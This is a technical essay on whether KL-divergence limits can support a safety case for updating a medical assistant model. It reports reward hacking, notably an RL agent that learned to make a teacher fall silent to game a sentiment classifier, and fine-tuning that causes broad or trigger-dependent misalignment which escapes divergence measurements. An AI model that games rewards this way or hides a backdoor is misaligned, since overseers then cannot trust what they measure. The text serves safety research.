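In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a limit that covers situations about as thoroughly as a KL limit can. Their divergence averages over the agent's own actions and takes the worst case over everything the environment might send back, over the agent's whole lifetime. They prove that even this limit may permit disaster if the reference is a model that has learned to predict what trusted people do.

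### Why a predictor leaves room for bad behaviour

The updated model can do something the trusted people would never do, even if the reference imitates them closely and the model stays close to the reference, because closeness in KL divergence is not transitive. Suppose doctors never recommend a certain drug, the reference recommends it once in 1,000 times, and the updated model is identical to the reference. The divergence is 0.001 nats from the doctors to the reference and zero from the updated model to the reference, but infinite from the updated model to the doctors.

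A good predictor has to leave some probability for things it has not seen. Cohen and colleagues work out how much for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis has predicted the data. Their Theorem 1 is as follows.

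1. Take an event that has never occurred in the predictor's data but is easy to describe.
2. For every hypothesis about how people act, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The twin's program is longer by at most some number of bits, $\Delta$. These bits describe the event, the reward and a target for the reward, plus a fixed amount of code for finding the actions. The twin therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
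4. Because the event has never occurred, the original and its twin have always made the same predictions. No amount of data has changed their relative weight.
5. When the event does occur, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The predictor thus gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
6. An optimizer that switches to the reward-seeking policy at this point therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, from the predictor, however long it continues.

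Step 5 holds for every sequence of actions, so it also limits the maximum divergence to $\Delta$ bits. Switching to this stricter measure does not remove the problem. The inequality $q\le e^kp$ still holds, but $p$ is the predictor's own probability of the bad behaviour after the event, which can be far higher than the probability for the people it imitates.

If the limit applies to a lifetime total, the optimizer can also copy the reference exactly, using none of the allowed divergence, until something unprecedented happens, and then use what it has saved. If the health company limited only the total for a day, at an average of 0.1 nats for each of a million answers, the total would be 100,000 nats. That is enough for a $\Delta$ of about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes of program. A separate limit on each answer would prevent this saving.

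More training data hardly helps. As the data include more simple events, the next new event may take more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is always unprecedented, and some steps, such as the trillionth, have very short descriptions.

The theorem shows that a harmful policy can fit within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find one. It assumes an optimizer that can work out how to get nearly maximal reward, and the result is worrying only where getting that reward requires harmful behaviour. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and $\Delta$ could be large for a real system. Cohen and colleagues answer that the idealized predictor represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure in the idealized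 case is a warning about predictors that approximate it more closely.

The health company is in a better position than the theorem's designers because it has tested the reference directly and does not have to infer the reference's safety from the doctors whose answers trained it. But the company has no test results for situations that have never arisen, and there "our doctors would never say that" is weak evidence about $p$.

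### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student line, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the line was. Each chat lasted 256 tokens. The agent's network limited the total KL divergence from the base model to either 10 or 20 nats per chat.

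With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty line a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its divergence budget on the first few lines. After that, staying silent added very little divergence, because the base model assigned a high probability to another empty line after a run of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the chat. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less successfully. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time.

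A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model of them. They also doubled the length of the chats without raising the budget. Empty lines stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer watching that figure.

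This supports two parts of the theory, that a predictor allows simple behaviour and that an optimizer can exploit this with little divergence, but it does not test the rest. The agent used its divergence budget immediately instead of waiting for a new event, and silence is a simple policy whether or not it earns the most reward. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The harm was also mild, since the teacher only seemed rude.

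To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help, and these requests become rarer over time. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within the same divergence of those people. But nobody has found a practical way to build such a reference, and Cohen and colleagues could not test one. The health assistant could roughly approximate it by passing unfamiliar questions to a clinician.

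### Narrow training with broad effects

An optimizer that waits for an unprecedented event is still theoretical, but training on one subject has repeatedly changed models' answers on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, it also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time.

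The effect also occurs with subjects closer to the assistant's. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice led to misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the rate for Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 per cent. Experts failed to predict the effect in a pre-registered survey reported in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) by Soligo and colleagues.

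A model's behavior depends on the form of a question as well as its subject. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code models to format their answers as Python strings, the misalignment rate rose in every model, including some that had seemed normal on the plain questions. They also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger word. A company could measure almost no divergence in such a model if its test questions never included that word.

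*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that misalignment induced by narrow training is more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, narrow training also induced misalignment, which a few good examples at first seemed to remove almost immediately. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. For a safety case, this brittleness is not very reassuring, because a superficial feature of one night's training data could decide whether the problem appears.

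A KL penalty during training, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original, reduces the effect considerably. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without the penalty. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the same field.

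| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, without → with penalty | Misaligned in the same field, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

This is good evidence for staying close to the original model. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty only on the fine-tuning data, yet it cut misalignment on general questions by about nine-tenths, so closeness on one kind of input carried over to another. However, the medical model with the penalty still had a misalignment rate of 1.6 per cent on the general questions, about 20 times the original model's 0.08 per cent. The 1.6 per cent rate is also about 1,600 times the assistant's tolerance, though the questions are not typical of a health service. Each figure comes from a single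 run.

The inequalities for a harmful event give the minimum divergence these changes require. On the general questions, the average KL divergence from the original must have been at least 0.91 nats for the medical model without the penalty. With the penalty, the minimum falls to 0.03 nats, so misalignment could rise 20-fold while the average divergence stayed small. A limit of 2.3 nats on the maximum divergence for every question would have ruled out both models, since the 20-fold rise requires at least 3 nats.

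Good training data do not fully protect against misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues trained on secure code, the misalignment rate on general questions rose from 0.08 to 1.34 per cent. Betley and colleagues saw no comparable misalignment after training on secure code, so this result may depend on the model or on chance. The result is still a reason to check a well-meant update on questions outside its subject.

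A model can diverge little on the questions used to measure it and still behave harmfully on others. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the Alignment Forum, Anna and Ed trained models on bad medical advice while using KL regularization to preserve their behaviour in other fields. The models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. A developer who measured divergence only on general questions would have seen little wrong with them, even though people using them as a health assistant would have received bad medical advice.

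Such a narrow fault is also unstable. Soligo and colleagues find that general misalignment fits the training data better and withstands disturbance better than narrow misalignment. They also find, as cited by Kaczér and colleagues, that misalignment spreads to other subjects after only a little training without the penalty. The company therefore could not use the penalty for one update and drop it for the next.

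The penalty can also prevent a model from learning a new task. On an artificial arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy, but the model with the penalty stayed at 0 or 1 per cent. On questions in Faroese, a language the original model could not handle, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (45 per cent) than without it (42 per cent). Kaczér and colleagues regard the penalty's effect on realistic tasks as an open question.

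### Can an assistant have an operational profile?

Safety engineers already have ways of stating which inputs a claim covers. They can limit the claim to an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For an automated car, it might be driving on motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. An operational profile adds how often each situation occurs, which gives the weights for an average.

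Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a profile into a safety case for image classifiers and similar components. They treat reliability as dependent on users' behaviour and estimate the probability that an input drawn at random from the profile will be misclassified. They combine the profile with evidence about robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the result. Their case studies include simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Profile-based testing is well established for conventional software, but in 2022 they described it as still in its infancy for machine learning and knew of only two recent works that explicitly used a profile in testing.

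For the health assistant, the profile would divide questions into kinds. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the traffic, the reference gives a harmful answer to it with probability $p_i$, and no answer to any question becomes more than $e^k$ times as likely, then

$$q\;\le\;e^{k}\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The company can update the shares each day by counting the questions in its logs, without retesting the model. It can also guard against any change in the shares by showing that every $p_i$ is below one in a million. At three million clean answers for each of 100 kinds of question, that takes 300 million answers, or 300 days of the assistant's traffic. Even then, the questions within a kind can change. Those about doses for children may shift to a different medicine or, as the rewording experiment suggests, just to a different wording.

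Declaring a domain is easier than enforcing it. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but the assistant has only the user's text. The company could restrict the assistant to adults' questions about common symptoms and use a filter to send everything else to a nurse, but the filter will miss a parent who asks for a dose without saying it is for a child. If 1 per cent of questions fall outside the domain and the reference would answer one in 100 of those harmfully, the filter has to catch 99 per cent of the out-of-domain questions to limit the harmful answers they cause to one per million questions overall.

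A general assistant has no such boundary to declare. Its developer can still measure a profile, but only of past use, and use can change within a year, as it did when people turned to ChatGPT for personal advice. Updates also change use, because people ask more of the kinds of questions that the new model handles well, or seems to. So a general assistant can have a profile with an expiry date, but hardly an operational design domain like a car's.

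For a narrower product such as the health assistant, the profile can limit the share of traffic that a new kind of question may reach before the company has to act. Suppose the company has 3,000 clean test answers for questions about a new medicine, which limits the reference's risk on them to one in 1,000. If the model never changed, these questions could make up 1 per cent of the traffic before they alone might use up the whole tolerance. If the company allows updates of up to 2.3 nats, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. Above that, the company has to test more answers or send the questions to a clinician.

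## Is the divergence bounded or only estimated?

Ordinary training gives a developer an estimate of the updated model's divergence but no bound. The argument from closeness needs a verified bound. The usual KL figure is an average over a few thousand sampled answers, which can miss the rare answers that the safety case is about. A KL penalty in the training objective does not bound the divergence either, and better estimators mostly reduce noise. However, a developer can use samples to bound how often an answer has become much more likely, and for small updates that may be enough.

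### A penalty sets a price

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the usual objective for training a language model by reinforcement learning as

$$\max_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training question, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, which is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the model as being penalized for raising the probability of answers that were unlikely under the reference.

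Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the value that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports for an openly released reasoning model. If the reference gives some answer with probability $e^{-50}$, or about 2 × 10⁻²², an updated model that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of 50 × 0.001, or 0.05 points of reward. The penalized objective still favors the answer if it earns 0.06 points more than the alternatives. The penalty does imply an upper limit on the divergence, because the best policy must score at least as well as the reference, but with these numbers the limit is 1,000 nats.

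The same KL penalty weight can also lead to different divergences. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. Across five training runs with the usual estimator of the penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence varied widely.

The KL figure in a training log is an average over the training questions. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit in its formula for the penalty. Each logged value also comes from a small batch. DeepSeek-R1's training used 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each. If the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 95 per cent of such batches would not contain one. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a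 broken model. The curve is useful for detecting those problems, but a rare harm is much harder to detect.

### A harmful answer that the sample misses

Suppose last night's training taught the health assistant to recommend a fatal dose in one answer in 10,000, and the reference gives such answers with probability $e^{-50}$. The assistant now gives 100 of these answers a day, ten times its tolerance. They add

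$$10^{-4}\times\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{e^{-50}}\approx 10^{-4}\times 40.8\approx 0.0041\ \text{nats}$$

to the KL divergence. If the update otherwise makes every harmless answer very slightly less likely, that subtracts 0.0001 and leaves a total of 0.0040 nats.

To estimate the KL divergence, the company draws 10,000 answers from the updated model and averages their log ratios. The chance that none of them recommends the fatal dose is $(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}$, or 37 per cent. If none does, every log ratio is −0.0001, and so is the estimate, although a true KL divergence is never negative. The chance of exactly one fatal recommendation is also 37 per cent. The estimate is then almost exactly right, but 0.004 nats would hardly alarm anyone who saw only the average. A real update also changes many harmless answers, and their contribution to the divergence would hide a figure this small.

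### What better estimators fix

Several estimators compete with the plain average. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, proposed two with lower variance, meaning that their results scatter less from sample to sample. If $L$ is the log ratio $\ln(P/Q)$ for a sampled answer, the three usual choices give these results in the example, where the true value is 0.0040 nats:

| Estimator | Value for each answer | Estimate with no fatal answer in 10,000 | Estimate with one |
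|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (plain) | $L$ | −0.0001 | 0.0040 |
| k2 | $L^2/2$ | 0.000000005 | 0.083 |
| k3 | $e^{-L}-1+L$ | 0.000000005 | 0.0040 |

The k2 estimator is biased, and one large log ratio makes its estimate about 20 times too high. The k3 estimator is unbiased and never negative. If the sample misses the fatal answers, however, both estimators give a tiny positive number that is as wrong as k1's negative one but looks more plausible.

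k3 doesn't always reduce the scatter either. Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 answers to each. The KL divergence was 6.76 nats per answer. With one answer per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. The k3 estimate had a standard deviation of 2.54 nats, and its average was too low, at 6.28. The updated model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more likely under the reference, which made $e^{-L}$ very large.

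Amini and colleagues propose a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a general method for reducing variance. At each token of a sampled answer, it replaces the log ratio of the token drawn with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The models compute those probabilities anyway, so the estimator adds little computation. It is unbiased, never negative and provably no more variable than the plain estimator. In the experiment its standard deviation was 0.11 nats, about what the plain estimator would achieve with twice as large a sample.

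This estimator can also detect some answers that the sample does not contain. If every fatal recommendation opens with a distinctive word, the two models already differ at the first token, and even one harmless sample gives the full 0.0040 nats. But suppose both models discuss a child's dose in one answer in 10,000, and in those answers the updated model always gives the fatal dose, while the reference would give it with probability $e^{-40.8}$. Each model's overall probability of recommending a fatal dose is the same as before, but the models now differ only after the discussion begins. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such discussion, in which case the estimate is exactly zero.

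Lower variance is more useful in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with the Rao–Blackwellized one, varying $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator produced 76 per cent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. Its five repeated runs were also more consistent than those with the plain estimator.

An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient, and training uses the gradient of the penalty to adjust the model's parameters. This happens because the software treats the sampled answers as fixed, even though changing the model changes which answers it produces. Shah and colleagues show that if developers put k1 directly into the training loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the KL penalty has no effect on average, whatever the value of $\beta$. In their experiments on mathematical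 problems, this set-up made training unstable at several values of $\beta$. Subtracting k1 from the reward instead gave the correct gradient and stable training, and set-ups with an unbiased gradient produced better models.

Many recipes instead put k3 in the loss, which trained stably in the same experiments. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k3's gradient is that of the opposite KL divergence, the weaker direction for preventing rare harms. A developer can therefore log the divergence in one direction while training against the other. The samples must also come from the model whose divergence is being estimated. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the result does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

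### Why samples give no upper limit

The company might accept a noisy estimate of the divergence if it came with an upper confidence limit, like the one a clean test gives for the reference's risk. But no such limit exists for KL divergence without further assumptions.

Two possible updated models could agree on nearly all their answers and differ only in where they put the last 1/10,000 of probability. The first puts it on ordinary answers that the reference gives equally often. The second puts it on text that the reference gives with probability $e^{-M}$, which makes its KL divergence higher by nearly $M/10{,}000$ nats. In 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 answers, none come from this last part, so the answers and log ratios are the same for both models. A method with 95 per cent confidence may fail on at most 5 per cent of all samples, so in most of that 37 per cent its upper limit would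 have to be at least as high as the second model's divergence. Since $M$ can be any size, no finite limit is safe.

$M$ can be large in real models too. It is about 1,340 for the high-reward text that Kwa and colleagues found, so that text could add 0.13 nats to the true divergence without appearing in the sample.

This argument resembles a proof by McAllester and Stratos (2018) in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, but their theorem concerns lower bounds on divergence rather than upper bounds. They assume an analyst who knows $P$ exactly but has only $N$ samples from $Q$, and they prove that a lower bound on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ that is valid for all distributions with high confidence will rarely exceed $\ln N$. The proof replaces $Q$ with a mixture of $Q$ and $P$ in which $P$ has a weight of $1/N$. The divergence from $P$ to the mixture is at most $\ln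 N$, but there is at least a one in four chance that all $N$ samples from the mixture come from $Q$, in which case the analyst cannot tell the mixture from $Q$.

With 10,000 samples, the theorem's analyst could not show that the divergence was above 9.2 nats, however far apart the distributions were. The health company wants to show that its divergence is small, and it can compute both models' probabilities for any answer it draws, so the theorem does not rule this out. An upper limit is hard to set because the log ratio has no known maximum.

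McAllester and Stratos also show what a ceiling would make possible. Their result concerns cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln Q(y)$ over answers from $P$. The KL divergence is this average minus the corresponding average of $-\ln P(y)$. If $-\ln Q(y)$ always lies between 0 and $F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average from $N$ samples is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

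of the true value. They note that a language model has such a ceiling if it always keeps a little probability spread evenly over all characters.

For whole answers, the ceiling is too high to help much. If the reference gives every token a probability of at least 10⁻¹¹, $F$ for a 300-token answer is about 7,600 nats. Estimating the cross-entropy to within 0.1 nats at 95 per cent confidence would then take about 11 billion answers, or 29 years of the assistant's traffic. More refined formulas need fewer samples when the log ratios vary little, but they still have to allow for unseen answers at the ceiling. If the company could prove that the log ratio itself never exceeds 2.3 nats, it would already have the limit on maximum divergence that its safety case needs, and it would not need the average.

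### What a sample can limit instead

A sample can support an upper limit on how often the log ratio is large, because a frequency cannot exceed 1. Let $\delta$ now be the probability that an answer from the updated model has a log ratio above some threshold $k$. The harmful answers at or below the threshold have a total probability of at most $e^kp$, and those above it have at most $\delta$, so

$$q\le e^{k}p+\delta$$

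Suppose the company draws 600,000 answers from the updated model, to questions in the same mix as users ask, and none has a log ratio above 1.61 nats, the natural logarithm of 5. By the rule for clean tests, $\delta$ is at most 5 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. If the reference's risk is at most one in a million, $e^kp$ is also at most 5 in a million, so the total is at most 10 in a million, which just meets the assistant's tolerance. The limit on the reference's risk also has 95 per cent confidence, so both limits hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

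In the fatal-dose example, about 60 of the 600,000 answers would have log ratios near 40.8, and the update would fail the check. The company could find these answers without a judge, because the check only requires both models to compute the probability of each answer. A direct test of the updated model needs only 300,000 clean answers, but someone or something has to judge whether each one is harmful.

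Even one answer above the threshold fails the check. If the log ratios followed a bell curve, an update with an average KL divergence of 0.05 nats per answer would have about a three in four chance of passing. That divergence is thousands of times the 0.000014 nats that a KL bound alone would allow. Real log ratios may have heavier tails, especially where the update has taught the assistant something new, such as the name of a medicine.

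### The KL term in recent training recipes

Developers of reasoning models have been loosening or removing the KL penalty. Many of their recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each question and rewards each by comparison with the others. The original method includes a KL penalty, but *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it. The paper argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point. With this and several other changes, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for DeepSeek's earlier model of the same size.

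*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to produce very long answers, explicitly adopts DAPO's removal of the KL penalty. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective in all its reinforcement-learning stages.

DeepSeek kept the divergence penalty but weakened it. DeepSeek-R1's training used a low coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, so its reference changed about 25 times. By the end, the penalty measured the distance from a recent checkpoint, so a small value gave no information about the distance from the original model. *EMA Policy Gradient* also replaces the fixed reference, using a moving average of the model's past versions.

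*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the k3 estimate to account for samples written by a slightly older version of the model. It also varies the penalty by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two methods that still use a penalty, REINFORCE++ and the method behind Kimi k1.5.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* contrasts its setting with training from human feedback, which aims to improve behaviour without moving too far from the initial model. A health assistant is closer to the second setting, so its developer has more reason to keep the penalty. Even in that setting, DeepSeek relied partly on limiting how long it trained on rewards based on human-style preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in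 R1's final stage, because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit errors in the reward.

Recipes without a KL term still restrict each step by clipping. The training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it exceeds a set multiple of its probability under the model that generated the sample. *DAPO* raises the usual limit on the increase from 20 to 28 per cent so that rare tokens can become common faster, which helps a model learn from a rare success but would also help a rare harm to spread. DeepSeek-R1's first stage used a clip ratio of 10, so a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. The limit also resets with each new batch of samples, so a token whose probability rose by 28 per cent each time would go from $e^{-50}$ to one in 10,000 in 166 rounds.

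Someone has to measure how far the finished model has moved, because this cannot be inferred from a coefficient or a clip ratio. Amini and colleagues measured 6.76 nats per answer, though for a small model and a simple task. That is about 480,000 times the 0.000014 nats that would keep a one-in-a-million harm within the assistant's tolerance. Even if the company had verified the figure exactly, a KL bound of 6.76 nats would allow the probability of that harm to reach 54 per cent. The check on individual log ratios would also fail, probably within the first few answers, because the average log ratio is four times the threshold.

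## Which methods enforce a bound?

A developer who cannot measure how far training has moved a model can still limit how far the answers shown to users move. The most practical way is to compare each finished answer's probability under the updated model and the reference model, and discard the answer if the update has made it too much more likely. This limits maximum divergence by construction, however the developer trained the model. It also prevents an update from adding answers that the reference model would almost never have given. Per-token budgets reduce copying in experiments, but at the settings tested their guarantees are far too loose for a one-in-a-million harm. Methods that certify a network's weights have been applied to much simpler tasks than writing medical answers.

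### Choosing among the reference's own answers

Jessica Taylor proposed an early method of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer needs a reference distribution over actions, such as those a trusted person might take, and a score to improve. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction $f$ of the reference's probability, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the reference's probabilities. Each surviving action becomes at most $1/f$ times as likely. For any cost $C$ that is never negative, therefore,

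$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[C(y)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[C(y)]$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows in advance how harmful each action is. With $f$ at 0.1, expected harm can rise at most tenfold, the same increase that a maximum divergence of 2.3 nats allows. Taylor proves that no other rule with this guarantee for every possible harm function achieves a higher expected score. A program that always picked the top-scoring action would have no such limit, because the reference might take that action only once in a trillion times.

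The health assistant's company cannot rank every possible answer, but it can get a similar guarantee by sampling, without computing any probabilities. It draws $n$ answers from the reference and shows the one that a scoring program rates highest. An answer $y$ can reach the user only if it is among the $n$, and the chance of that is at most $nQ(y)$. With two draws, the risk at most doubles, even if the scoring program is bad and the company retrains it every night. But every answer still comes from the reference, so the most an update can do is improve the choice between two of the reference's answers.

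### Rejecting answers that have become too likely

The company can let the updated model write the answers by using a rejection rule that Vyas and colleagues designed for copyright protection. The company applies this rule to each question.

1. Draw an answer $y$ from the updated model.
2. Compute its probability under the updated model and under the reference.
3. If $P(y)/Q(y)$ is at most a fixed limit $c$, show the answer. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

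Let $\nu$ be the share of answers that pass for a given question. Every answer that passes has a probability of at most $cQ(y)$ in a single draw, and discarding the others multiplies the probabilities of those that remain by $1/\nu$. Adding up the harmful answers gives

$$q\;\le\;\frac{c}{\nu}\,p$$

With $c$ at 2 and $\nu$ at 0.8, the risk can rise by a factor of at most 2.5. The company has to draw 1.25 answers per question on average, and both models have to process each answer. For copyright, Vyas and colleagues check each output against several safe models, chosen so that for any given work, at least one model never had access to it. The health company has to check its outputs against only its reference model.

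A lower limit reduces $c$ but also $\nu$, so it does not always reduce the permitted risk. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting the limit at the median ratio, which lets half the answers pass and adds a factor of two to the bound. They also prove that the rule changes the probability of any event by at most $1-\nu$ compared with the updated model. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, users therefore see most of the update's intended effect.

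They illustrate the rule with an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of small photographs and treated the two as copyrighted. A generator trained on all the data reproduced both pictures. Two more generators, each trained on half the data, reproduced one picture each, and the rule used these two as its safe models. Each picture was far more likely under the full generator than under the one trained without it, so the rule could filter it out. The experiment shows the rule removing a frequent fault, but it is too small to test the rule's effect on an event with a probability of one in a million, where the evidence comes from the proof instead.

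The acceptance rate depends on how much the update has changed the probabilities of whole answers. If the log ratios follow a bell curve, 80 per cent of answers pass a limit of 2 when the KL divergence is about 0.18 nats per answer. At the 6.76 nats that Amini and colleagues measured after training a small model on film reviews, only about one in 20 would pass. The company would then need 20 draws per question, and the risk could rise 40-fold. The rule therefore suits small updates. It can still allow an update that would fail a check on a sample of answers before release, because a single answer with a high ratio fails that check, while the rule discards only that answer.

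### When one question has a low acceptance rate

The factor $c/\nu$ applies to each question separately. Even if the average acceptance rate is 0.8, some questions may have a rate of only 0.01, and the risk on those questions can rise 200-fold. The company cannot measure the acceptance rate on every question that users will ask.

It can avoid the problem by changing what happens after a rejection. Instead of drawing again from the updated model, it can show a fresh answer from the reference. An answer then reaches the user in one of two ways. It passes the check, with a probability of at most $cQ(y)$, or it replaces a rejected answer, with a probability of $(1-\nu)Q(y)$. Together these give

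$$q\;\le\;(c+1-\nu)\,p\;\le\;(c+1)\,p$$

With $c$ at 2, the factor is 2.2 when 80 per cent of answers pass, and it cannot exceed 3. The company no longer has to assume anything about the acceptance rate, but it has to keep the reference available to generate answers as well as score them.

Vyas and colleagues also give a smoother version of their rule, in which an answer above the limit passes with probability $cQ(y)/P(y)$, so an answer just over the limit nearly always passes. If no event's probability differs by more than 20 percentage points between the two models, at least 80 per cent of answers pass at any limit of 1 or more. At a limit of 1 with repeated draws, the risk could then rise by at most a quarter. But apart from the effect of rescaling, the rule at that limit removes every increase in probability that the update made, and those increases are usually the reason for updating.

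The hard rule makes it difficult to use new knowledge at any reasonable limit. If the updated assistant starts naming a new medicine that the reference would almost never have named, the rule rejects nearly all of those answers, right or wrong. Users get the old advice until the company tests and adopts a new reference.

### A budget for each token

The rejection rule can act only once an answer is complete. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead controls each token as the model writes it. It pairs a "safe" model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a more capable "risky" model that may have memorized copyrighted books. For the health assistant, the reference would be the safe model and the updated model would be the risky one.

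At each token, the method considers every distribution within a KL budget of $k_t$ nats of the safe model, and uses the one closest to the risky model. The solution is a weighted geometric mean. If $Q_t$ and $R_t$ are the safe and risky models' next-token probabilities, then

$$P_t(y)\;\propto\;Q_t(y)^{w}\,R_t(y)^{1-w}$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. If the risky model is already within budget, $w$ is 0 and the method leaves it alone. Otherwise a short numerical search finds the smallest weight that meets the budget. The search runs after the software has applied the temperature and similar settings, so the limit applies to the distribution from which the software actually samples.

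He et al. use the chain rule to show that if these budgets add up to at most $K$, the KL divergence of the complete text from the safe model is also at most $K$, for any prompt. Unspent budget carries over, so what the method saves on easy words, where the two models agree, is available for later words where they differ. If the prompt itself looks memorized, because the risky model assigns much higher probability to some of its words than the safe model does, the method subtracts a "prefix debt" from the initial budget. Copying tends to begin early in a continuation, and this debt makes the method rely on the safe model there. The trade-off between copying and quality was worse without either feature.

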